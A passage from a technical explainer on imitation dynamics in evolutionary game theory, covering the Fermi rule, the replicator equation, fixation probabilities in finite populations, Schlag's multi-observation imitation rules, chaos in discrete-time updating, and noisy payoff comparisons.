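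*Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) studies two people who repeatedly play a simplified ultimatum game and sometimes change their actions when their payoff disappoints them. Their aspirations adjust as they play. In the limit they reach efficient outcomes, so they don't keep losing the money through refusals, but the model does not favour any particular split.

### A ceiling on cooperation

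Whether people look at others' payoffs or their own can also determine how much they cooperate. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) call a rule purely extrinsic if the chance of switching to a new strategy depends only on payoffs in the current population. That chance must rise with the payoffs of people who already use the new strategy and must not rise with anyone else's. A rule is purely intrinsic if the chance of switching depends only on one's own payoffs and falls as one's current payoff rises. Neither kind may have a built-in bias towards a particular strategy.

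Their two extrinsic examples are the Fermi rule, under which the chance of copying rises smoothly with the payoff gap, and the Moran process, in which a random person copies someone chosen with probability proportional to payoff, much as in imitation of success. Their two intrinsic examples are aspiration, in which people switch strategies without copying anyone when their payoff falls short of an aspiration level, and introspection, in which people compare their payoff with what they would earn from the other strategy.

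Foster and colleagues prove that under a broad class of extrinsic rules, including both of their examples, cooperators make up at most half the population on average in the long run. The result requires a game with two strategies in which every defector earns more than every cooperator, whatever the mix of strategies. It also requires occasional random switches to be equally likely in both directions. If everyone earned the same, cooperation and defection would then be equally common by symmetry, and giving defectors higher payoffs can only reduce cooperation from that level.

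The proof allows people to differ from one another. The result is most striking when cooperation is in everyone's own interest. In a public goods game, each of N players has an amount, which can differ between players, and either contributes it or keeps it. The contributions are multiplied by r and shared equally among all the players. With eight players and r = 12, somebody who contributes 1 gets 1.5 back from their own contribution, so everyone should contribute. But a player who contributes nothing gets the same share without paying 1, and so always earns more than the contributors. Extrinsic players copy that player, and each loses 0.5 by doing so.

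Foster and colleagues calculated the long-run outcome for groups of two to eight players whose contributions differ in size. They used 280,000 combinations of settings for the aspiration rule and 28,000 for each of the others. Neither extrinsic rule produced more than 50% cooperation. Both intrinsic rules did so in 36% of combinations, but that figure depends on how many combinations had r above N, because the proportion was 90% when r was above N and zero when it was below. Intrinsic rules therefore exceed 50% only where contributing raises the contributor's own payoff, which it doesn't in the usual public goods dilemma. In simulations with up to 100 players, cooperation under introspection stayed well above 50% when r was high enough, but the aspiration rule's advantage shrank as the group grew.

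Imitation driven by dissatisfaction fits neither definition, because the decision to abandon a strategy depends only on one's own payoff, but the choice of a new one depends on what other people are doing. It would still favour defection in this public goods game, because contributors always earn less than defectors, so they abandon their strategy more often and then copy people at random.

The ceiling does not apply to the stag hunt, where stag hunters who find a partner earn more than hare hunters. It also need not apply when a population plays in several separate groups, since contributors in a group with many contributors can earn more than defectors in a group with few.

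## What does the Fermi rule predict, and when does it match the replicator equation?

The rules so far that lead to the replicator equation all make net switching between two strategies exactly proportional to the payoff gap. The Fermi rule does this only approximately, but Foster and colleagues note that it is a common way to model how strategies spread.

Under the Fermi rule, somebody observes one random person and copies that person with probability

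1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the other person's payoff minus the observer's own. The number β, called the selection intensity, is zero or positive and sets how strongly payoff gaps affect copying. If β is 0, the observer copies half the time, whatever the payoffs. If β is 1, the observer copies someone who earned 3 more with probability 0.95, someone who earned 1 more with probability 0.73, and someone who earned 1 less with probability 0.27. As β grows, the rule approaches imitate-if-better.

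Under the Fermi rule with any finite β, people sometimes copy someone who did worse, which never happens under pairwise proportional imitation. But the Fermi rule works without known limits on payoffs, because its formula always gives a probability between 0 and 1.

### A formula from physics

In statistical physics, the Fermi function gives the probability that a particle such as an electron occupies a state with a given energy, and β corresponds to inverse temperature. At high temperatures, energy differences hardly affect which states particles occupy, just as payoff differences hardly affect copying when β is low.

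The economist Lawrence Blume applied the formula to games in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), which studies players on a lattice who interact only with their neighbours. Blume's players choose between strategies according to what each strategy would earn, not by copying others.

Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, turned the formula into a copying rule. In their game, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator earns a temptation payoff above 1, and all other payoffs are 0. Each player plays against its four nearest neighbours and itself, adds up its payoffs, and sometimes compares its total with that of a random neighbour. They wrote the rule with a noise level K, equal to 1/β, to allow for irrational choices. They also wanted a rule that suited their approximation method.

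In this model, β affects whether cooperation survives. Cooperators can survive in clusters, but they disappear once the temptation payoff exceeds about 1.85 when K is 0.1, or about 1.66 when K is 0.5. In a large population where everyone could meet and observe everyone else, cooperators would lose at every β above zero. On a lattice, people also play against the same neighbours they copy. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) points out that the replicator equation assumes otherwise, and that this difference can change the outcome of coordination games.

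In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) applied the rule to finite populations in which any individual can observe any other. The rest of this section uses their setting.

### Net copying follows a curve

Suppose there are two strategies, and that A has a higher expected payoff than B by some gap. A B user who observes an A user copies with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)). An A user who observes a B user sees the same gap with the opposite sign, and copies with the remaining probability, since the two always add up to 1. Subtracting one from the other gives

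(1 − exp(−β × gap)) / (1 + exp(−β × gap)) = tanh(β × gap / 2)

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Putting it into the mean dynamic gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_A − π_B)/2)

When β × gap is small, tanh(β × gap / 2) is approximately β × gap / 2, so the equation is approximately the replicator equation multiplied by β/2. When β × gap is 0.5, net copying is 2% lower than this approximation gives. The shortfall is 8% when β × gap is 1, and 40% when it is 3.

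With two strategies, the curve affects only how fast the shares change. Net copying always has the same sign as the payoff gap, so the strategy with the higher expected payoff grows at every β above zero. The tipping share in the stag hunt, above which stag hunting spreads, therefore stays at 3/4. Setting β to 1/2 matches the copying rate c = 1/4 from the earlier examples. When 80% hunt stag, that share rises by 0.008 in a round under either rule. When 10% do, it falls by 0.051 under the Fermi rule and by 0.0585 under the proportional rule.

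With three or more strategies, the direction of change can differ too. Suppose that 20% of people use a strategy with a payoff of 3, 50% use one with a payoff of 4, and 30% use one with a payoff of 0. The average payoff is 2.6, so the first strategy grows under the replicator equation. But it shrinks under the Fermi rule with β = 2, because it loses users to the slightly better strategy almost as readily as it gains them from the much worse one, and the better strategy has more users than the worse one.

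*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) compared the Fermi rule with three others in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players always cooperated, always defected, or began by cooperating and then copied their opponent's last move. Some also switched strategy at random. Each rule produced the same kinds of long-run behaviour, but a stable mixture of strategies required more random switching under the Fermi rule than under the others. This difference may be partly due to the scale of payoffs rather than the shape of the Fermi curve. The paper's linear copying rule divided payoff gaps by the largest possible gap, but its Fermi rule did not, so the same gap had a much stronger effect on Fermi imitators.

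### No value of β is special

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which models whether AI researchers will keep to ethical agreements, states in a footnote that the Fermi rule gives the replicator dynamic when β is 1. This is incorrect, because the replicator dynamic requires net copying to be proportional to the payoff difference, and under the Fermi rule the relationship is curved at every β above zero.

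The value β = 1 cannot be special, because the effect of β depends on the units of payoff. If payoffs are in cents instead of dollars, every gap becomes 100 times as large. Under the replicator equation, the shares still follow the same path, at a different speed, but under the Fermi rule with β = 1, the probability of copying someone who earned a dollar more rises from 0.73 to almost 1. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows more generally that multiplying every payoff by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by that number, while adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing.

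The strength of selection at a given β therefore depends on the payoffs. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also sets β to 1, but describes this as a high intensity of selection. In that model, people add up their payoffs from all their neighbours, so the payoff gaps between them can be large.

The error in the footnote does not affect the results of *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, which use a β of 5. Everyone in that model starts with an endowment of 1. If expected payoffs differ by at most 1, β = 1 is a fair approximation to the replicator equation, with net copying at most 8% too low. A β of 0.1 would be even closer, though the population would change more slowly.

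β could also change over time. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, people compare their payoff with what another strategy would earn them, and offspring inherit their parents' sensitivity to payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma that starts with β at zero, the sensitivity keeps rising, as one would expect if less erratic learners earn more.

### Expected and realised payoffs

The tipping share of 3/4 holds for every β only if hunters compare expected payoffs. This comparison is reasonable if they play many games before reconsidering their strategy, as Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco assume. Hunters who reconsider after a single game compare realised payoffs instead.

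Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, derived the replicator equation from a rule in which people compare average payoffs and sometimes copy someone who earned less. José Fontanari shows in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* that neither assumption is necessary, because pairwise proportional imitation based on single results also leads to the equation, in both two-player games and games in larger groups.

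Like Schlag's theorem, Fontanari's proof depends on proportionality, which makes lucky and unlucky results average out. A nonlinear function's average value generally differs from its value at the average input, so Fontanari concludes that a nonlinear rule such as Fermi cannot produce the replicator equation in this setting.

In the stag hunt, this moves the tipping share. When a stag hunter and a hare hunter compare results, the stag hunter has earned 4 with probability x and is ahead by 1. Otherwise the stag hunter has earned nothing and is behind by 3. The share of stag hunters therefore changes at rate

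dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x tanh(β/2) − (1 − x) tanh(3β/2)]

The bracket equals zero when x is

tanh(3β/2) / [tanh(β/2) + tanh(3β/2)]

| β | Tipping share, expected payoffs | Tipping share, realised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Very large (imitate-if-better) | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If β is 1 and 70% of a large population initially hunts stag, hunters who compare expected payoffs all end up hunting hare and earning 3, while hunters who compare single results all end up hunting stag and earning 4. As β approaches zero, this difference disappears because the Fermi curve is nearly straight over the whole range of payoffs. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) makes the more general point that when selection is weak, a model with random payoffs can be replaced by one with fixed payoffs.

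Most of the difference also disappears if hunters compare their average payoffs over two hunts instead of one, which brings the tipping share at β = 1 back to 0.73.

Curvature helps stag hunters, who lose by 3 but win by 1, because it reduces the effect of large gaps more than small ones. For the same reason, it hurts the risky strategy in the earlier choice between a certain 3 and a 40% chance of 10, where that strategy wins by 7 and loses by 3. People who compare single results under the Fermi rule drift towards the risky strategy, which has the higher expected payoff, only if β is below about 0.49. Above that, they drift towards the safe one, as they do under imitate-if-better. The Fermi rule is therefore not an improving rule in Schlag's sense, though it comes close when β is small.

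### The chance that a newcomer takes over

In a finite population, a better strategy can disappear by bad luck before it spreads. Its fixation probability is the chance that it takes over the whole population when it starts with one user. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) shows how to calculate this probability when people revise one at a time, compare expected payoffs and never try a strategy at random.

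Suppose that j of the N people use strategy A. The number rises by one when a B user copies an A user, and falls by one when an A user copies a B user. Both kinds of meeting are equally likely, so the probability of a fall divided by the probability of a rise depends only on the two copying probabilities. Under the Fermi rule, this ratio is very simple:

γ_j = exp(−β × gap_j)

where gap_j is the expected payoff of A minus that of B when A has j users.

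Write φ_j for the probability that A eventually takes over from j users. It is 0 when nobody uses A and 1 when everybody does. In between, the next change takes A to either j + 1 or j − 1 users, so φ_j is an average of φ_(j+1) and φ_(j−1), weighted by how likely each change is. Rearranging gives

φ_(j+1) − φ_j = γ_j (φ_j − φ_(j−1))

Each extra user therefore adds γ_j times as much to A's chances as the user before. The first adds φ_1, and all N additions together must make 1, so

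φ_1 = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2…γ_(N−1))

If the gap stays the same however many people use A, the terms form a geometric series and the formula becomes

φ_1 = (1 − exp(−β × gap)) / (1 − exp(−N × β × gap))

| β × gap | Fixation probability, N = 100 | Fixation probability, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| −0.01 | 0.006 | practically 0 |

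Even when β × gap is 0.1, a lone newcomer's strategy dies out nine times in ten. A B user who observes the newcomer copies with probability 0.525, and the newcomer copies a B user with probability 0.475, so the first few changes are close to a coin toss. If ten people start with the strategy instead of one, it takes over the population 63% of the time. A large population does not improve a single newcomer's chances much, but it prevents a worse strategy from spreading by luck.

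In the stag hunt, the gap depends on how many people hunt stag. With 100 hunters, the general formula gives the following:

| β | One stag hunter takes over from 99 hare hunters | One hare hunter takes over from 99 stag hunters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0041 | 0.0114 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000003 | 0.0082 |

Under the replicator equation, neither newcomer could succeed, because both start on the wrong side of the tipping share. Under the Fermi rule, the hare hunter has the better chance at every β above zero, which affects which of the two equilibria prevails in the long run.

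Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco replaced the sums in the formula with integrals to get a closed expression for any β and any starting number. This expression agreed closely with simulations of only 20 people. They also applied it to the snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. The replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors, but without mutation a finite population must eventually lose one of the two. From almost any starting share between 25% and 75%, cooperators took over about 15% of the time with β = 0.05 and about 2% of the time with β = 0.1.

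Such a population may stay mixed for a very long time. Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially with both the population size and β. For a large population, the replicator equation's prediction of a lasting mixture can therefore be more useful than knowing that one strategy will eventually take over.

### From finite populations to the equation

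The 2005 paper by Traulsen and colleagues asks which equation a finite process approaches as the population grows. It compares two processes.

The first is the Moran process, which comes from population genetics. At each step, one individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. The chance of reproducing is proportional to fitness, defined as 1 − w + w × payoff, where w lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the game's payoff affects fitness. As an imitation rule, it requires people to know the payoffs across the whole population.

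The second process needs only two payoffs. A random person observes another and copies with probability

1/2 + (w/2) × gap / (largest possible gap)

People copy an equally successful person half the time and sometimes copy a worse one, as under the Fermi rule. But here the net copying probability is w × gap / (largest possible gap), which is exactly proportional to the gap. In a very large population, this process follows the standard replicator equation at a constant speed. The Moran process instead leads to the adjusted replicator equation:

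dx_i/dt = x_i(π_i − π̄) / (Γ + π̄), with Γ = (1 − w)/w

The extra denominator makes evolution slower when the average payoff is high, as *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) points out. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff therefore slows the Moran process but has no effect on the Fermi rule.

Within one population, the denominator is the same for every strategy, so it changes the speed but not the path. With two populations, it can change the outcome. Traulsen and colleagues use Richard Dawkins's "battle of the sexes", in which males are faithful or philandering and females are coy or fast. Coy females do well when most males philander, and fast females do well when most males are faithful. Faithful males do well when most females are coy, and philanderers do well when most females are fast. The shares circle an equal mix forever under the standard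 equation but spiral into it under the adjusted equation, because each sex has its own average payoff and the two speeds vary separately.

These results change again in finite populations. Under the local copying process, the shares tend to spiral outwards in any finite population until one strategy disappears. Under the Moran process, they spiral outwards below a critical population size and inwards above it. In a small enough population, chance can therefore reverse the direction that the equation predicts.

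For large N, Traulsen and colleagues describe both processes with an equation that has one term for the average change and another for random fluctuations. The fluctuations shrink as the population grows, with a typical size proportional to 1/√N and a variance proportional to 1/N. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* (2006), by the same three researchers, extends this description to any number of strategies and to mutation.

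The Fermi rule makes the fluctuations easy to calculate. When a stag hunter and a hare hunter are compared in a random order, the probabilities of switching in the two directions add up to 1 whatever they earn. The variance after one round is therefore about x(1 − x)/N. Suppose that 80% hunt stag and β is 1/2, so that the share of stag hunters rises by 0.008 in an average round:

| Number of hunters | Average change in a round | Typical fluctuation in a round |
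|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.0004 |

In a typical round, chance changes the share five times as much as selection does among 100 hunters, but only a twentieth as much among a million. Over many rounds, the effect of selection grows relative to that of chance even in the smaller group, because changes in the same direction add up while random fluctuations partly cancel.

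### What is universal under weak selection

The term "weak selection" can refer to two different conditions. If β × gap is small, the Fermi curve is nearly straight and the average change follows the replicator equation. If N × β × gap is also small, chance dominates, and every strategy's fixation probability is close to 1/N. The replicator equation is a good guide to the Fermi rule when β × gap is small but N × β × gap is large. With a β × gap of 0.01, for example, the equation describes a population of 10,000 well but a population of 100 poorly.

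Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, studied how much the choice of rule matters when N × β × gap is small. They considered all rules under which the probability of copying depends on β × gap and never falls as the gap grows. For games with two strategies, nearly all such rules give the same fixation probability to a first approximation, once β is rescaled. The scaling factor is twice the slope of the copying probability at a gap of zero, divided by that probability at the same point. For the Fermi rule, it is 2 × (1/4) / (1/2) = 1. The Moran process gives the same first approximation.

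One consequence is the one-third rule for coordination games in large populations. When selection is weak, a newcomer's strategy has a better than 1/N chance of taking over if its tipping share is below one third. The tipping share is 3/4 for stag hunting and 1/4 for hare hunting, so a lone hare hunter's chance is above 1/N and a lone stag hunter's is below it. In the table for 100 hunters, where 1/N is 0.01, the hare hunter's chance is 0.0114 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, it is only 0.0082, because selection is no longer weak enough for the rule to apply.

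Wu and colleagues found limits to this universality. Different copying rules still agree on the fixation probability up to second order in selection strength but can differ at third order, while different versions of the Moran process can differ at second order. If a copying rule has zero slope where the payoff gap is zero, as when the Fermi formula uses the cube of the gap, the first-order term is zero and the one-third rule generally fails.

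Rules under which nobody copies a worse or equal result have no weak-selection limit. If people compare expected payoffs under pairwise proportional imitation, a strategy with a constant advantage can only gain users, so it always takes over from a single user, however small the advantage. Under the linear rule of Traulsen and colleagues, the same strategy usually dies out when it starts with one user. Both rules lead to the replicator equation in a large population, so the equation alone doesn't determine what happens to a strategy that starts with one user.

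The time a strategy needs to take over a population depends more on the update rule than its probability of taking over does. Without selection, a strategy that starts with one person and eventually takes over a population of N people needs on average 2N(N − 1) steps under the Fermi rule and N(N − 1) under the Moran process. For 100 people, that is 19,800 and 9,900 steps. Under weak selection, the change in these times depends on the game in a similar way for all the rules, but under stronger selection it does not. In some games, a strategy that always earns more than its rival takes longer to spread through the population than one with no advantage, because its advantage shrinks as it becomes common.

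These results also assume that everyone can meet and observe everyone else. Wu and colleagues note that on a network, the order of events can matter even under weak selection. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma may spread if a random individual dies first and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, but it never spreads if an individual reproduces first and its offspring replaces a neighbour.

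## What changes when people observe several others or copy the best one?

Most of the copying rules so far let people observe only one other person before deciding. Farmers and firms can often observe several. Extra observations can speed up learning, but copying whoever did best can lead nearly everyone to the worse strategy.

### The best rule with two observations

Schlag (1996), in *Which one should I imitate?*, keeps the model behind pairwise proportional imitation but lets everyone observe two people. Suppose the observer earned x and the others earned y and z. Write M for the highest possible payoff and R for the range between the lowest and the highest. Under Schlag's adjusted proportional imitation rule, the observer copies the person who earned y with probability

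½ × ([y − x]₊ / R) × (1 + (M − z)/R)

and copies the person who earned z with the same probability after exchanging y and z. Without the last factor, this would amount to picking one of the two at random and applying the ordinary proportional rule. The last factor lies between 1 and 2, and is larger when the other observed person did badly.

For example, suppose payoffs range from 0 to 10 and the observer earned 3. If the two others earned 10 and 0, the observer copies the person who earned 10 with probability 0.7. Someone who looks at only one of the two, chosen at random, does so with probability 0.35. If the others earned 10 and 5, the observer copies the person who earned 10 with probability 0.525 and the person who earned 5 with probability 0.1. In the published version, *Which One Should I Imitate?* (1999), Schlag concludes that people must sometimes copy the second most successful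 person in the sample, but always less often than they copy the most successful.

An observer who sees two people is more likely to copy one of them when the other did badly, because the probabilities of copying cannot add up to more than 1. An observer who earned 0 and sees two 10s already switches for certain, copying each with probability one half. When one of the two earned little, the observer is unlikely to copy that person, so the probability of copying the other can be higher. This does not bias learning, because the third person's payoff changes the probability of copying between any two people by the same factor in both directions. Net copying between them stays proportional to the gap between their payoffs.

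No rule is best in every situation. Schlag constructs a rule that copies at the double rate when the other observed person's payoff was in the lower half of the range, and otherwise never copies. It beats the adjusted rule if all payoffs are low, but people who use it learn nothing if all payoffs are high. Schlag therefore considers only rules that always do at least as well as the best rule for one observation. None of these ever does better than the adjusted rule.

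In a large population whose members observe each other at random, the share of strategy i changes in each round by

x_i(π_i − π̄) × (1/R) × (1 + (M − π̄)/R)

This is an aggregate monotone dynamic, a term that Schlag takes from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang. In such a dynamic, a mix of strategies with a higher expected payoff than another also has a higher average growth rate. The dynamic is the replicator equation multiplied by a positive factor that is the same for every strategy but can change as the strategies' shares of the population change. In the replicator equation itself, the factor is constant.

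Here the population learns up to twice as fast as with one observation, and the advantage is greatest when average payoffs are low. In the earlier choice between a certain 3 and a 40% chance of 10, the share of an evenly divided population choosing the risky option rises to 54.1% in the first round, compared with 52.5% under one observation. In a single population, only the speed changes, as with the Moran process, so the tipping point in the stag hunt is still three quarters.

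### Matching Pennies

With two populations, the factor can change the outcome, as in the battle of the sexes. *Sophisticated Imitation in Cyclic Games* (Hofbauer and Schlag, 2000) studies games such as Matching Pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree, the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. The loser would always have won by switching, so the only equilibrium is mixed, with half of each population playing heads. Members of the two populations meet at random and sometimes copy others in their own role.

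Their rule, sequential proportional observation, extends imitation of success. People consider the members of their sample one at a time and stop as soon as they copy someone. The probability of copying each person rises linearly from 0 at the lowest possible payoff to 1 at the highest. People who copy no one keep their own strategy. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, people copy the first person with average probability π̄ and otherwise go on to the next. A second observation therefore multiplies the speed of learning by 1 + (1 − π̄), just as under Schlag's adjusted rule. With very many observations the factor approaches 1/π̄, which gives the adjusted replicator equation of the Moran process at full selection strength (w = 1).

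In the 1998 working paper, Hofbauer and Schlag find that if few people receive information in each round, long-run play is close to the equilibrium if and only if people observe more than one person. Even then, play circles the equilibrium without settling there.

Suppose that 80% of matchers and 20% of mismatchers play heads. The matchers win only 32% of the time. Both populations do better with tails, so the share playing heads falls in each. This moves the matchers towards the equilibrium share of one half and the mismatchers further below it. If everyone revises after observing one person, both shares fall by 9.6 percentage points. With two observations, the matchers' share falls by 16.1 points and the mismatchers' by 12.7, because the population with the lower average payoff learns faster, which pulls play towards the equilibrium.

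When people revise in rounds, they respond to the last round's shares and overshoot, which pushes play away from the equilibrium. If each person observes one other, nothing counteracts this push, and play spirals towards the extremes. If each observes two, there is also an inward pull, which is stronger than the outward push except near the equilibrium, where both populations earn almost the same and so learn at almost the same speed. Play ends up on a cycle where the two effects balance. The shares swing between roughly 39% and 61% if 1% of each population revises in a round, and between roughly 47% and 53% if 0.1% revises.

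### Copying the best result in a sample

People who see several others' results may adopt the strategy that earned the highest payoff among those results and their own. This rule is called imitate the best. They may instead average the payoffs for each strategy and adopt the one with the highest average.

Schlag shows that neither rule is improving when people observe two others. Suppose the safe strategy pays 3 and the risky one pays 10 with probability 0.32 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 3.2. Under either rule, the population drifts towards the safe strategy, because people who observe only two others see a 10 too rarely to make up for the many zeros.

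With larger samples, imitate the best goes wrong in the opposite direction. If the probability of a 10 is lowered to 0.2, the risky strategy's mean falls to 2. If half the population uses that strategy, a random observation shows a 10 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Ten observations include at least one 10 with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, and everyone who sees a 10 adopts the risky strategy, however many zeros they also see.

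The table follows a very large population that starts evenly divided and in which everyone imitates the best after every round:

| Others observed | Chance of seeing a 10 at the start | Long-run share using the risky strategy | Long-run average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0% | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 37% | 2.63 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 95% | 2.05 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 100% | 2.00 |

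Observing more people lowers this population's average payoff. The highest payoff in a sample depends on how much a strategy can yield and how many chances it has had to yield it, but not on how often it fails. With five or more observations, the risky strategy spreads even when it starts out rare, because each lucky user attracts enough imitators to replace the unlucky users who abandon it.

In a large sample, the risky strategy is likely to produce at least one 10 but unlikely to average more than 3. Among ten results, the probability of at least one 10 is 0.89, while the probability of an average above 3 is only 0.12. Among a hundred results, a 10 is practically certain, and the probability of an average above 3 is below 0.01. Averaging is still unreliable in small samples. With three results, a single 10 lifts the average above 3, and at least one 10 appears almost half the time.

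A population may also contain more than one kind of learner. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (Golman, 2010) compares populations that imitate the best, populations that follow the replicator equation, and mixtures of the two. In certain games, a mixed population almost always reaches an equilibrium that a population using either rule alone almost never reaches. Even a small share of learners using the less common rule can change the outcome, so modeling only the most common rule can give the wrong prediction for the whole population.

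### When everyone revises at once

If everyone copies the same top earner in the same round, the whole population switches together, but if people revise one at a time, at most one person switches per step. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) studies the second case in a population with two strategies and several types of people, who can earn different payoffs from the same strategy. At each step, one random person adopts the strategy of the current highest earner.

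Finite populations of this kind can fluctuate forever. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (2020) traces the fluctuations to people playing anti-coordination games, in which it pays to do the opposite of what others do. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that the fluctuations in the shares vanish as the population grows. One revision among N people moves a share by at most 1/N, and the next person to revise responds to the new payoffs. In their simulations of 40 to 320 people, the gap between the highest and lowest long-run shares narrowed as the population grew.

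Simultaneous revision can prevent an anti-coordination game from settling down at any population size. Suppose that drivers choose between roads A and B. Each meets one random other driver's choice, earning 1 if they took different roads and 0 if they took the same one. If a share x takes road A, the expected payoffs are 1 − x on A and x on B. Under the replicator equation, any population that uses both roads approaches an even split. If people instead revise in rounds, x changes each time by

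m × x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

where m measures how much copying takes place in a round. When m is below 4, the population still approaches an even split. Between 4 and 6, it overshoots and ends up alternating between two values, which are 28% and 72% when m is 5. When m is 8, the shares are chaotic. A population that starts with 40% on road A has 1% there nine rounds later, while one that starts with 40.1% has 82%.

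Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, found chaos in a round-by-round replicator equation with only two strategies. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, prove that unmodified pairwise proportional imitation can also produce chaos in games like the road example. Some equilibria attract the population whatever the step size, but others become unstable when the steps are large, and in some games chaos follows. A biological model with separate generations always converges in the same games, although it too becomes the replicator equation when the steps are very small.

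Their chaos is Li–Yorke chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points where any two populations that start at different points keep coming arbitrarily close together and then drifting apart.

Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, show that a modified proportional rule can produce chaos in every two-strategy anti-coordination game with random matching. They multiply the copying rate by one number when strategy A has the higher payoff and by another when strategy B does. Everyone responds to the payoffs at the start of each period, whose length δ is at most 1. If A's equilibrium share p is not one half and both multipliers take the largest values the model permits, they prove that chaos occurs whenever δ exceeds a threshold below 1 that depends on p. If p is one half, the unmodified rule produces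 chaos if δ can be made large enough. With short periods, the population settles at the equilibrium, as the replicator equation predicts.

Even when chaos is proven, it may never be observed, because the chaotic starting points can be so rare that almost every population still converges. With the largest multipliers and long enough periods, the equilibrium repels nearby populations if p is between one third and two thirds, but it may not outside that range. In simulations with p = 0.25 and δ between about 0.718 and 0.739, one starting point led to the equilibrium and another to chaotic behaviour. Bielawski and colleagues also limit how strongly people respond to large payoff gaps, which allows a stronger response to small ones. With suitable multipliers and long enough periods, the equilibrium then repels nearby populations in every game of this type.

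These conditions require far more copying than Schlag's rule allows. In the road example, m is 1 if everyone observes one person per round and copies in proportion to the gap, so the population never overshoots. When m is 8 and 25% of drivers use road A, every driver on road B switches to A in a single round. This could not happen if each of them observed one random person, because three quarters would see another user of road B. Each driver would have to observe several people and act on all the observations before payoffs had time to change. Staggering the revisions also prevents chaos. If only a tenth of these drivers revised in each round, m would fall to 0.8.

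A sharper response to small payoff gaps can cause overshooting even when each person observes only one other. Suppose that all drivers compare average payoffs over many trips and use imitate-if-better. From 49%, the share on road A moves to 74%, 55%, 30% and then 51%, without settling down. If drivers compare single trips instead, each payoff is either 0 or 1, so imitate-if-better is identical to the proportional rule and the population approaches an even split.

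Observing more people does not have to cause overshooting either. Under the sequential rule of Hofbauer and Schlag, drivers copy at most one member of their sample, and the share on road A never crosses one half. With a very large sample, the population reaches an almost even split in one round.

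## What happens when payoffs are noisy or popularity counts?

People often misjudge the payoffs they compare. A farmer can only estimate a neighbour's harvest, and an AI developer may judge a rival's model by its score on a short test. Such errors affect copying in the same way as luck in the game itself, because both make the gap people observe differ from the gap in expected payoffs.

### Noise in a single comparison

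Suppose strategy A's expected payoff is 1 higher than B's, but anyone who compares the two sees A either 4 ahead or 2 behind, with equal probability. The average observed gap is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so the observations are right on average. The table shows net copying towards A. Under the proportional rule in this example, people copy with a probability equal to one quarter of the gap they see.

| Rule | Accurate observation | One noisy observation | Average of two noisy observations |
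|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Imitate-if-better | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Imitate-if-better produces no net copying on average, because A looks better exactly half the time. The Fermi rule still favors A slightly. Its net copying is 0.96 when A appears 4 ahead and −0.76 when A appears 2 behind, which averages to 0.10. The curve is so flat at large gaps that a lead of 4 has only slightly more effect than a deficit of 2.

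Noisy payoffs don't affect the proportional rule, because it is linear. They don't affect imitation of success either. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) shows that this rule still leads to the replicator equation when people respond to noisy payoffs.

The errors in the example are symmetric, since the observed gap is always 3 too high or 3 too low. Symmetric errors can weaken net copying under the other two rules but can't reverse its direction. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation of 3, net copying under imitate-if-better is 0.26. The error in the gap is symmetric whenever people misjudge both payoffs independently and in the same way, even if they are more likely to overestimate than to underestimate. Copying moves in the wrong direction only when the two payoffs vary differently, as with the safe and risky strategies.

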